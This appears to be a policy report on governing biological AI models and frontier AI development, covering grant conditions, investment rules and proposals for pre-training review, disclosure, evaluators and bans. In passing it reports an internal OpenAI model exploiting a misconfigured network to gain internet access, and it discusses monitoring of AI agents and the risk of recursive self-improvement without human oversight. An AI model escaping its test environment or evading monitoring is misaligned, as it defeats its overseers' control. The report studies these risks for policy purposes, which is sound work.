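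The reports also disagree about whether to rely on NIH. The Belfer plan would start there because NIH's system already exists. That would be faster than creating a new board, but Bloomfield and colleagues criticise NIH's access committees as slow, hard to appeal against and too close to the research they fund. The central office proposed in the Belfer plan might address some of these criticisms, depending on how independent Congress made it.

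### Adoption by December 2026

As of December 2026, no government, journal or major database appears to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels. In August, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no federal framework for the risks of biological training data. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still describes the levels as a proposal.

Some existing arrangements resemble parts of the proposal. The GISAID virus database requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms, which is close to what BDL-1 would involve. *Science* published a study by Microsoft researchers on how AI-designed sequences could get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, now controls tiered access to some of the study's data and tools. This is a precedent for journals, though it covers only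 one paper.

The US government has also acted even earlier in the process. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of some advanced laboratory equipment, partly because rival countries could use it to generate datasets. The restriction doesn't limit what American laboratories post online. In June 2026 members of both houses of Congress introduced legislation to designate biological data a strategic national resource. That designation could support wider data collection as easily as tighter security.

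Federal agencies are assembling more data for AI under the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up scientific discovery. Judd (2026) warns in a policy memo that they are doing so without coordinated governance, and calls for a federal system that makes data easier to use while securing the sensitive parts. Building access tiers into that system now would be cheaper than adding them later. Delay would also weaken the proposal, because any functional data that laboratories publish before the rules take effect would count as existing data and be exempt.

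## Conditions on research grants and investment

A government can influence how people build biological models without a new law like the one Bloomfield and colleagues want, by attaching conditions to research funding. Universities build most of these models, and many American universities depend on federal grants. A grant condition is a requirement that a researcher or institution accepts in return for funding. Oversight begins at the application or the award, so a funder can ask about risks before the researchers have gathered their data or booked computing time.

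### How NIH's rules bind a university

American biologists have worked under such conditions for about 50 years. In 1976, a year after the Asilomar conference, NIH issued its first guidelines on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. The guidelines are a condition of funding, not a law. NIH (2026) calls them a "term and condition of award" in a table comparing them with a proposed replacement. A university that takes NIH money and does recombinant DNA research has to register a biosafety committee with NIH and update the details every year. It also has to report serious accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures to dangerous agents immediately.

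The proposed replacement, which NIH published in August 2026, covers a much wider range of laboratory research on biohazards. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), it would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH funding, even if someone else pays for the project. A grant to one department would therefore bring biohazard research across the university under NIH oversight.

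Neither version covers AI models. The draft counts disease-causing viruses, genetically modified cells and toxins as biohazards, but only "in laboratory settings". A researcher who trains a model on thousands of viral genomes handles none of these.

### What the 2024 policy said about AI models

A separate set of conditions deals with "dual-use" research, which scientists do for good reasons but others could misuse. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) divided the riskiest federally funded work into two categories. Category 1 covered experiments on listed agents and toxins that could produce dangerous knowledge or products, and Category 2 covered work that could create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one more dangerous than its natural form. Researchers had to identify such work, a committee at their institution had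 to assess it, and the funding agency decided whether to pay for it. An institution that broke the rules could lose funding for the project and for its other life sciences research.

The policy placed computer-based research outside this system, in a section of voluntary guidance. It encouraged institutions to oversee such research, whoever funded it, if it could produce "potential dual-use computational models directly enabling the design of a PEPP" or of a novel biological agent or toxin. Institutions were supposed to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly.

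Under this guidance, a university would have considered the right questions at the right time, before training a model. But a university that ignored it would not have broken any grant condition or risked any funding. The word "directly" also narrowed its scope. The guidance would have covered a model built to design more transmissible flu viruses, but might not have covered a general DNA model that someone could later fine-tune for the same purpose.

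### Executive Order 14292 and the policy of July 2026

Universities had prepared for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous "gain-of-function" work, in which scientists make a biological agent more harmful.

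OSTP missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an adviser to NIH, told the magazine Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This is research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of, for example, making a biological agent spread more easily or evade immunity. If a project only might have such a result, an independent body must review it first and recommends funding only if it concludes that the project falls outside the ban.

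The policy treats computer-based research more leniently. It applies to proposals that include plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. But purely computational research, including building models and using them to design novel agents, is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". That term covers foreign institutions and people that the government will list, as well as research in certain countries. The exception therefore depends on who takes part and where, not on what the model learns.

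Even for projects the policy doesn't prohibit, every lead researcher who applies for life sciences funding must state in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy counts genomics and bioinformatics as life sciences research, so a group training a model would apparently have to make this statement too. It could truthfully answer no, because the definition covers only research with a biological agent, and a model isn't one.

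The new policy is less demanding than the old one in one respect, because it drops the advice that universities should assess risky models before building them. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will instead monitor how AI and biology are coming together. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies for this, but the policy gives the group no power over grants.

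Scientists have given the policy mixed reviews. Even some who want tighter rules worry that its vague wording could make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The 2024 policy relied partly on lists of agents, and the new one replaces those lists with judgements about risk. That could help with a new, unlisted virus, but it leaves more for each researcher to interpret.

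The agencies had until mid-November to explain these judgements in guidance for institutions. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, listed no such guidance from NIH. NIH was still pausing the projects it had identified as potentially dangerous.

### One grant application

Suppose a university group asks NIH for $800,000 to train a model on flu genomes and on measurements of how mutations help the virus evade immunity. It hopes to predict which strains the next vaccine should target, and plans to publish the weights. Once the July 2026 policy is fully in effect, NIH would have several chances to ask about risk:

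| Point in the project | What the policy requires | What a reviewer could also ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the application | The lead researcher states that this isn't dangerous gain-of-function research, and the university certifies the application | Does the model need the data on immunity, or would genomes be enough? |
| While NIH considers it | NIH checks the statement, and the independent body may audit it | How will the group find out what the model can design? |
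| When NIH makes the award | The group and the university accept the policy as a condition | Should the training take place in a secure environment? |
| During the project | The researcher keeps checking, and must stop and report within 24 hours if the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research | Can the model do anything that the application didn't mention? |
| At publication | Nothing specific to a model | Should the group publish the weights or offer access through an API? |

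NIH could make any of the answers in the last column a condition of the award, but the policy doesn't require it to request them. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" statements each year, chosen at random. An auditor reviewing this group's statement would probably confirm that the group isn't handling any viruses and check nothing else.

Other NIH rules tend to encourage research groups to be open. NIH asks many applicants for a plan to manage and share their data, and since October 2026 grant holders have had to report their data sharing in progress reports. The plan would be a natural place to ask whether a group should restrict some of its data or its model, but at present it mainly gives researchers a reason to share.

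The review changes much more if the group also wants to make ten of the variants its model designs. If the group expects the variants to evade immunity and cause serious harm, NIH can't pay for the work. If that is merely possible, a university committee with at least five experts has to help the lead researcher weigh the benefits and risks and write a plan to prevent dangerous gain-of-function research. The independent body then tries to give its recommendation within 90 days. The plan can include cybersecurity and limits on sharing information, so the government could also set conditions on the model at this point.

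Ten laboratory samples would therefore bring more scrutiny than a model that can design thousands of variants. This makes sense for preventing accidents, since a computer file can't infect anyone, but less sense for preventing misuse, because the group could publish the model and others could then make the variants.

### If the money is private

If a foundation funds the same project at the same university, the government still learns about part of it. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must look for privately funded gain-of-function work by its researchers and report it every year to its main federal funder. The report would cover the ten laboratory samples but not the model.

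Suppose the group leaves the university and forms a company with venture capital. The policy "strongly encourage[s]" organisations without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later. A company that never plans to apply for a grant or government contract can ignore this. The policy acknowledges that the government would need a new statute to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research at American organisations.

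The company's investors could ask all the questions a grant reviewer could. They have similar leverage because they can withhold money or pay it in stages. But no federal grant policy requires them to ask, and they might see a safeguard that delays the model's publication as a cost.

### Restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI

The US government restricts some private investment in AI according to how a company trains its models. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in certain Chinese technologies, and the Treasury Department's rule, which covers China, including Hong Kong and Macau, took effect on 2 January 2025.

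Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a law firm's chart of the rule, gives the conditions under which Americans may not invest in a company that develops an AI system. One is that the system is for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. The others depend on the amount of computation used in training:

- more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations for any AI system
- more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a system trained on "primarily biological sequence data"

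For some other AI systems, the investor may go ahead but has to notify the Treasury.

The investment rule's biological threshold is a tenth of its general one, whereas in Biden's 2023 order on AI safety it was a thousandth. The rule's general threshold is ten times lower than the order's, and its biological threshold is ten times higher. The compute thresholds would bar an American fund from investing in a Chinese company that trained a DNA model with as much compute as Evo 2 (2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations), but not in one that trained a language model with as much as DeepSeek V3 (3.28 × 10<sup>24</sup>), even though the language model used more. They would also allow the fund to invest in a company with a model like the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, which took roughly 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

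The rule applies to funding, the earliest stage of development. Investors look at the models a company has already developed or is developing, so the rule usually affects funding for the company's next models. To comply, a careful investor has to ask how much compute the company uses and whether its data are mostly biological. Grant reviewers have no similar duty to ask.

#### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

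On 18 December 2025 Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela while under Nicolás Maduro's regime, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). It also adds hypersonic systems and supercomputing to the technologies covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* notes that the Act's provisions last seven years.

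The Act didn't change the thresholds by itself. It left the technical details to new Treasury regulations, which are due by March 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The Treasury proposed them on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes the main changes:

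| | Rule in force in December 2026 | October 2026 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Bans some investments according to the system's use or training compute, and requires notification of others | Bans investment in a covered company that develops any AI system |
| Biotechnology | Not a separate sector | Bans investment in many activities, including the development of drugs, vaccines and biofuels |

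*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the Treasury's proposed rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. If the Treasury adopts the rule, the compute thresholds will no longer matter, and a Chinese company with a small protein model will be treated much like one with a frontier model. Investors will also have one less reason to ask how a company trained its model.

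#### A rule about security

None of these rules checks whether a model is safe. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) explains that Congress wanted to keep American money and expertise from helping rival states with military modernisation, surveillance and human rights abuses. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes the proposal as part of the technology competition with China. The ban on investing in vaccine developers fits this purpose much better than it fits biosecurity.

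The ban on investing in a Chinese company still applies if the company filters viruses out of its training data or lets outsiders test its model. A fund subject to the ban may invest any amount in an American company that trains a similar model with no safeguards. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, covering both semiconductors and AI. Officials may learn a good deal from them about who is investing in China, but the notifications aren't safety reviews.

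Still, under the rule, the government already expects investors to find out about compute and biological data. This answers a practical objection to overseeing funding, that investors can't be expected to know how a company trains its models. A safety rule could similarly require investors in biological AI to obtain a risk assessment, though somebody would have to judge its quality.

### What funders are asked to do, and what they have done

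Most of the proposals for funders rely on incentives. Carter and Butchello propose a system of managed access that would check who uses a biological tool. They want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who host their models with such checks, and to pay for technical projects, workshops and new hosting platforms. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly want the government to pay for secure training environments.

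Subsidies make sense because a university group may not be able to afford to run a controlled service for years, as large companies can. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. A university group might do the same if a funder paid for the hosting. But a subsidy alone won't persuade a group that wants the citations and goodwill that come with open weights, so the funder would also have to make controlled access a condition of the grant.

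Public funders have so far attached firm conditions mostly to steps before a model is trained and after it produces a design. Before training, NIH requires researchers who use its restricted human genetic data to meet security standards, chiefly to protect the privacy of the people the data came from. After a model designs a sequence, making it requires physical DNA. Under guidance that NIH issued on 13 November 2026, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting on 13 July 2027. The same requirement will apply to machines for making DNA from 11 October 2027. These requirements would make it harder to misuse any biological model, including one that no rule on training covers.

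Philanthropic money has gone into designing safeguards. For instance, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio paid for Carter and Butchello's report. Such work is useful, but it places no obligations on people who receive grants to train models. Epoch AI's survey found that few biological models have documented safeguards, which suggests that firm funding conditions are rare or have little effect.

### How far money can go

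Funding conditions suit biological models better than most rules for large AI companies do, because the conditions can cover university groups and small models. They also apply while changes cost little. A reviewer who thinks a flu research group should leave out its data on immunity can suggest this before the group spends anything on training.

An agency can also adopt a condition without waiting for Congress to pass a new law on AI, and can revise it for the next round of grants. The disadvantage is that a condition is easier to undo than a statute. The government spent years developing the 2024 version of the dual-use policy, and universities prepared for it, but a new president ordered its replacement the day before it was due to start.

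An institution that violates the July 2026 policy can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of federal life sciences money. Agencies must also state in awards that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue a university for fraud if it lies about complying. Since October 2025, the terms of new NIH awards have let the agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, as far as the law allows. This gives NIH a way to stop a training project that is already under way, which few AI laws provide.

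A condition that covers only the funded project could miss small models. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, one training pass for the open version of ESM3 would take about 4,500 chip-hours and cost about $9,000. That excludes salaries and failed experiments, but a professor could pay for such a run from a departmental budget without applying for a grant. NIH's draft biosafety policy places its condition on the whole institution, so it would cover this run if it included models.

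Neither kind of condition binds a company that can fund its work with private investment, as EvolutionaryScale could when it trained ESM3. The rules on buying DNA have the same gap, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close it. Tightening only the conditions on grants might encourage some researchers to move risky work to companies, where the government sees less of it.

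Funders have a conflict of interest, as universities' own review committees do. An agency that has made flu prediction a priority wants the flu project to succeed, and its staff look better if the project produces an impressive model. The independent review body is a reasonable response, because its members may not have conflicts of interest and it can audit researchers who say their work poses no problem. However, the funding agencies set up the body and make the final decision on each grant.

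The body may also lack the knowledge to judge a model. The July 2026 policy lists the fields the body should draw on, including microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. AI isn't on the list, although the body can add other fields it considers relevant.

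## Proposals for review before and during training

Grant conditions have little hold over companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which train their models with money from investors and customers. To oversee these companies before release, governments would need other tools. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) is a detailed plan for Congress from August. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation in November. Janků, in his article for the Centre for Future Generations, would have governments intervene before development begins. Between them, these proposals cover five options, from the least intrusive to the most:

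| Option | Trigger | Reviewer | Power | Proponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of how AI helps to build new models | The end of each quarter, or a big change in automation | Federal regulator | To see | ARI |
| Evaluation before a model helps develop its successor | A new frontier model is ready for internal use | The company, with an agency that can lengthen the wait | To set conditions | Amodei |
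| Outside evaluators inside the company | Being a frontier developer | Independent organisations or government examiners | To see, and usually to publish | Amodei, ARI |
| Approval before a large training run | A plan to start the run | Government agency | To stop | Janků; Amodei supports a power to block |
| Ban on certain systems | Starting to build one | Regulator or prosecutor | To stop and punish | Janků |

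### Disclosing how AI helps to build AI

In October 2026 ARI proposed that companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. ARI's August plan describes how such a scheme could work. It would cover developers that have begun a training run of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the threshold is based on spending instead of revenue, the plan would cover the well-funded start-ups that are not subject to most of the duties in the state laws.

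Under ARI's proposal, a developer would file a report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research. ARI borrowed this timetable from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges. The main figure would be the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous work. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time AI replaced, but only as a supplement, because these are harder to audit.

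The reports would also describe how closely people supervise the AI's work. ARI's suggested criteria for meaningful oversight include whether people can step in before the AI's output goes into further research, and whether there is too much output for anyone to assess properly.

Suppose the company in the running example gives its new model to its researchers in July, and by mid-August the share of research computing that AI uses autonomously has risen from 10% to 35%. California might receive a summary of the risks in October. Under ARI's plan, the company would tell a federal regulator about the change within four business days of discovering it. The regulator could then examine the company, but couldn't penalise it for a truthful disclosure alone.

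Anthropic has already published figures of this kind. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that a person set a high-level goal and checked the result, while Claude did most of the work in between. None of the work measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were running at any time, and monitoring software flagged about 100,000 records of their conversations each week. After further filtering, about 50 of these reached a human reviewer. Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the filters work, so a regulator would need to know how often people check the records that the filters discard.

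#### Whether anyone can define self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether the term covers a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes a related problem: one federal proposal relies on measures of self-improvement and on certified assessors that don't yet exist.

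Amodei replies that self-improvement is a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. The law has to set a threshold somewhere in between, and any threshold will be partly arbitrary.

This problem affects disclosure least because disclosure doesn't require a precise boundary. Anthropic admits that the boundary between "AI-led" and "collaborative" work is subjective, but a rise in the AI-led share from under 1% to 26% in six months is informative wherever the boundary lies. Comparing companies is harder, because a rival that reports 15% might be more automated than Anthropic but stricter about what counts as AI-led.

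A log of computing jobs would make the figures easier to compare. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record all its computing in chip-hours, with details such as the type of work, the user and the model. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat, but only with safeguards well beyond the basic log.

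Congress could also start by measuring industry-wide trends. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how AI systems research and develop later models.

### Evaluating a model before it works on its successor

An evaluation before internal use addresses the gap in oversight of that use more directly than a report does, because the company must evaluate the model before its staff can use it. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. He also proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend this period.

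On 30 November, Anthropic announced a shorter version, which it describes as an experiment. It said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much such waits would slow it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays to two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so their result isn't an independent check.

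| Wait before each new model helps with research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The delay can exceed a single wait because the wait applies again to each new model, but it doesn't grow much longer because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it applies to every small improvement. But Amodei's wording, "significantly greater capabilities", would let a company improve an internal model in steps that each look insignificant. Kwon and Casper described the same difficulty with state reporting rules.

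A waiting period is useful only if someone makes use of the time. Lorica likes the idea of testing internal models before they work on their successors, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies release a model to the public for three to nine months before it can do that work. Customers who use a chatbot to write emails won't discover how it behaves when it can edit training code. A better test would give the model an isolated copy of the company's research tools and plant opportunities to misuse them.

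Models that keep learning while people use them also raise a problem of timing. The Centre for Future Generations article points out that current evaluations assume training ends before use begins. A rule for these models would need to set how much change requires another evaluation, or require one at fixed intervals.

### Outside evaluators inside companies

A company can let in outside evaluators if its own assessment isn't enough. Two developers began doing this in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, compares the METR staff the company has let in to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes that company's arrangements.

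| | What the assessors may see | What they may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have access similar to an employee's | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Less freely than METR |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | What falls within the scope each has agreed with OpenAI | Independent reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

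METR's access at Anthropic seems more useful than OpenAI's arrangement for overseeing early decisions, since an assessor with a fixed scope may miss problems outside it. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, which makes it less likely that one group's blind spots will limit what gets examined. All of these assessors can warn the company and publish their findings, but none can stop a training run.

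A METR report of 5 November shows what outsiders can learn from this kind of work. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then brought forward their forecasts, and all now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that Anthropic redacted part of the report. Readers can't judge whether a redaction is justified, so it matters a good deal whether METR can publicly object to one.

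#### Secrecy and security

Companies have good reasons to limit what visiting evaluators see, since an evaluator's laptop gives thieves another way to reach model weights or training methods. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off in which access to technical information improves an audit but makes a leak more likely. They suggest giving auditors tiered access, limiting how long it lasts and how much they can retrieve, or having them work in a "clean room", a controlled space for viewing sensitive material.

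Evaluators can answer many important questions without much technical access. Minutes of the decision, interviews with staff and the dates in a test log would mostly settle whether a company tested a model before giving it to its researchers, without access to the weights. To judge the quality of the tests, an evaluator would need to rerun some of them. Gomez and colleagues also find that audits of a model go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around its safeguards, while findings about management last longer.

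ARI wants a standing federal team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, to examine whether each company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. The annual audits in Illinois check only whether companies follow their frameworks. Private firms could help with the federal examinations later, once there are enough competent ones, but the government would always judge whether a framework is adequate.

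Lorica doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand these systems. He also worries about private evaluators, because banks paid the rating agencies that gave high ratings to risky securities before the financial crisis. To address such conflicts of interest, ARI would have developers pay into a fund that the regulator administers, cap the share of an evaluation firm's revenue that can come from one developer, and rotate examiners. In the last phase of its plan, the developer would choose one evaluation firm and the government would assign another. These rules would make it harder for a developer to pick a lenient examiner, but they do little about the shortage of qualified examiners.

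### Approval before a training run

All of the options so far leave the decision to train with the company. Janků would require safety guarantees before development. Lifland quotes a somewhat weaker proposal from Amodei, under which the government could follow a well-defined procedure to block the training, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. The two proposals differ when the agency does nothing, because a company that needs a licence has to wait for an answer, while one subject only to a blocking power can go ahead.

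ARI's version would let senior officials order a company to halt development, internal use or release immediately in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm, present or imminent. This standard suits a model that has just broken out of its test environment better than a training run that hasn't started, because a plan seldom provides evidence of imminent harm. For foreseeable problems, ARI would have companies write the conditions for stopping development into their own frameworks, subject to federal minimum standards.

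#### Judging a model that doesn't exist

An agency can't test a model before the company has trained it, and forecasts based on compute or loss leave out much of what post-training adds. In a letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed avoiding part of this problem by reviewing developers instead of individual models. It reasoned that a system's abilities come from a combination of the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power it uses.

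Before a training run, an agency can inspect a developer to check who has access to the weights, whether the training machines can connect to the internet, when the company will test the model, and which results would make it stop. Lorica describes an incident in September in which an internal OpenAI model exploited a misconfigured network to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. An inspector might have found the misconfiguration before the run without knowing anything about the model's abilities.

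This kind of check is closer to inspecting a laboratory than to approving a drug. It would not settle the hardest cases, such as a well-secured company that plans to train a model far more capable than any before it. Lifland accepts that officials would have to make contested judgements, but he would rather leave these to officials than to companies with a stake in the answer. His group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to capabilities research, which doesn't require predictions about any particular model.

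### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has applied something like this inspection to itself. According to Amodei's essay, as quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided on "a higher standard of alignment and security". It mainly wanted time to better secure its weights and improve the alignment of its models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

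The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland points out that the company is delaying a training run and not stopping its research. Staff can keep looking for better methods in November and December, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than a November run would have. What the company mostly loses is six weeks of the new model's help. As a rough illustration, if that model would have made research 6% faster than the existing one does, going without it for 42 days costs:

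$$0.06 \times 42 \approx 2.5 \text{ days}$$

The group's own model is more complicated, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the delay. He expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic continues the practice, because it would apply to one AI model after another.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks can make Anthropic lose its place among those companies but barely change when somebody builds a dangerous model. Slowing progress also wasn't the main purpose, so a fairer test is whether the weights are harder to steal in January than in November. The public could learn that from METR if its staff investigate and publish their findings.

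The delay is good evidence that a developer can postpone a frontier training run for safety reasons and survive. It's weaker evidence that others can rely on developers to do so, because Anthropic set the standard, decided when it had met it, and could have chosen to start on time.

### Competition between developers

A licence could favour large companies over small ones. At the prices used earlier, a run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $278 million. If the run would take 90 days, keeping its chips idle for a 30-day review costs about $93 million. A company with many customers can use the chips to serve them during the review, but a start-up that has rented the chips for its only big run probably can't.

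ARI answers this objection by limiting its rules to a handful of rich developers, so a small laboratory would have nothing to file. That protects most small firms, but one about to become a serious competitor would face all the rules just as it reached the frontier. An agency could reduce this burden by accepting applications months ahead and promising a decision by a fixed date.

Informal approval may be worse for small firms than a written licence, because they are less likely to learn the criteria. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the unpublished federal testing framework as a de facto licensing system. ARI claimed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

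#### Slowing down together

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which is a reason for companies to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI has since endorsed compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

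However, American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to develop better products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to limit supply. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

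Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could, for example, tell companies that they may share details of a security flaw but not their launch dates.

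The antitrust objection mostly concerns private agreements. Anthropic decided on its delay alone, which carries less antitrust risk than a pact with OpenAI would. A waiting period set by Congress would carry even less, because each company would be obeying a statute. The antitrust problem is therefore as much an argument for legislation as against slowing down. Lorica is sceptical of coordinated slowdowns but thinks short delays to finish safety tests are a reasonable compromise.

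### Banning certain systems

Janků's proposed ban depends on a workable definition of the forbidden systems. He refers to a proposal to regulate long-term planning agents, which pursue a goal through many steps over a long period. But an agent that can plan a year-long fraud probably has much the same skills as one that can manage the construction of a hospital.

Safety researchers would also need an exemption. Janků's own article mentions that developers may deliberately create dangerous models to improve their safety methods. A ban on deceptive models could stop a researcher from building a small one to learn how to detect deception. The British government faced this problem with image generators and responded with a power to authorise testers.

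A temporary ban on all frontier development avoids the problem of definition because it covers nearly everything. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race ahead, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their successors without human involvement, but he would prevent that with a speed limit instead of a pause.

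Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Lifland is right, neither waits of 60 or 90 days nor a ban in one country would be enough.

Enforcing a ban on frontier systems would require finding violators, and satellite pictures of a data centre don't show what kind of model a company is training there. A ban would therefore need many of the same tools as the milder options, including computing logs that auditors can check and inspectors who can enter the company's premises.

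### Comparing the options

Few of these proposals have a record to judge them by, so lawmakers who adopt one would need to decide beforehand what would count as success:

| Option | Stages | Information it requires | What would show that it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Internal use, and any earlier stage where AI does the work | Computing logs by type of work, and how much of the AI's output people check | Auditors can reproduce the figures, and officials learn of a jump in automation early enough to respond |
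| Evaluation before a model helps develop its successor | Internal use | Tests with realistic research tools, and a record of changes to the model | Some models fail and the company fixes them, while those that pass cause few serious incidents |
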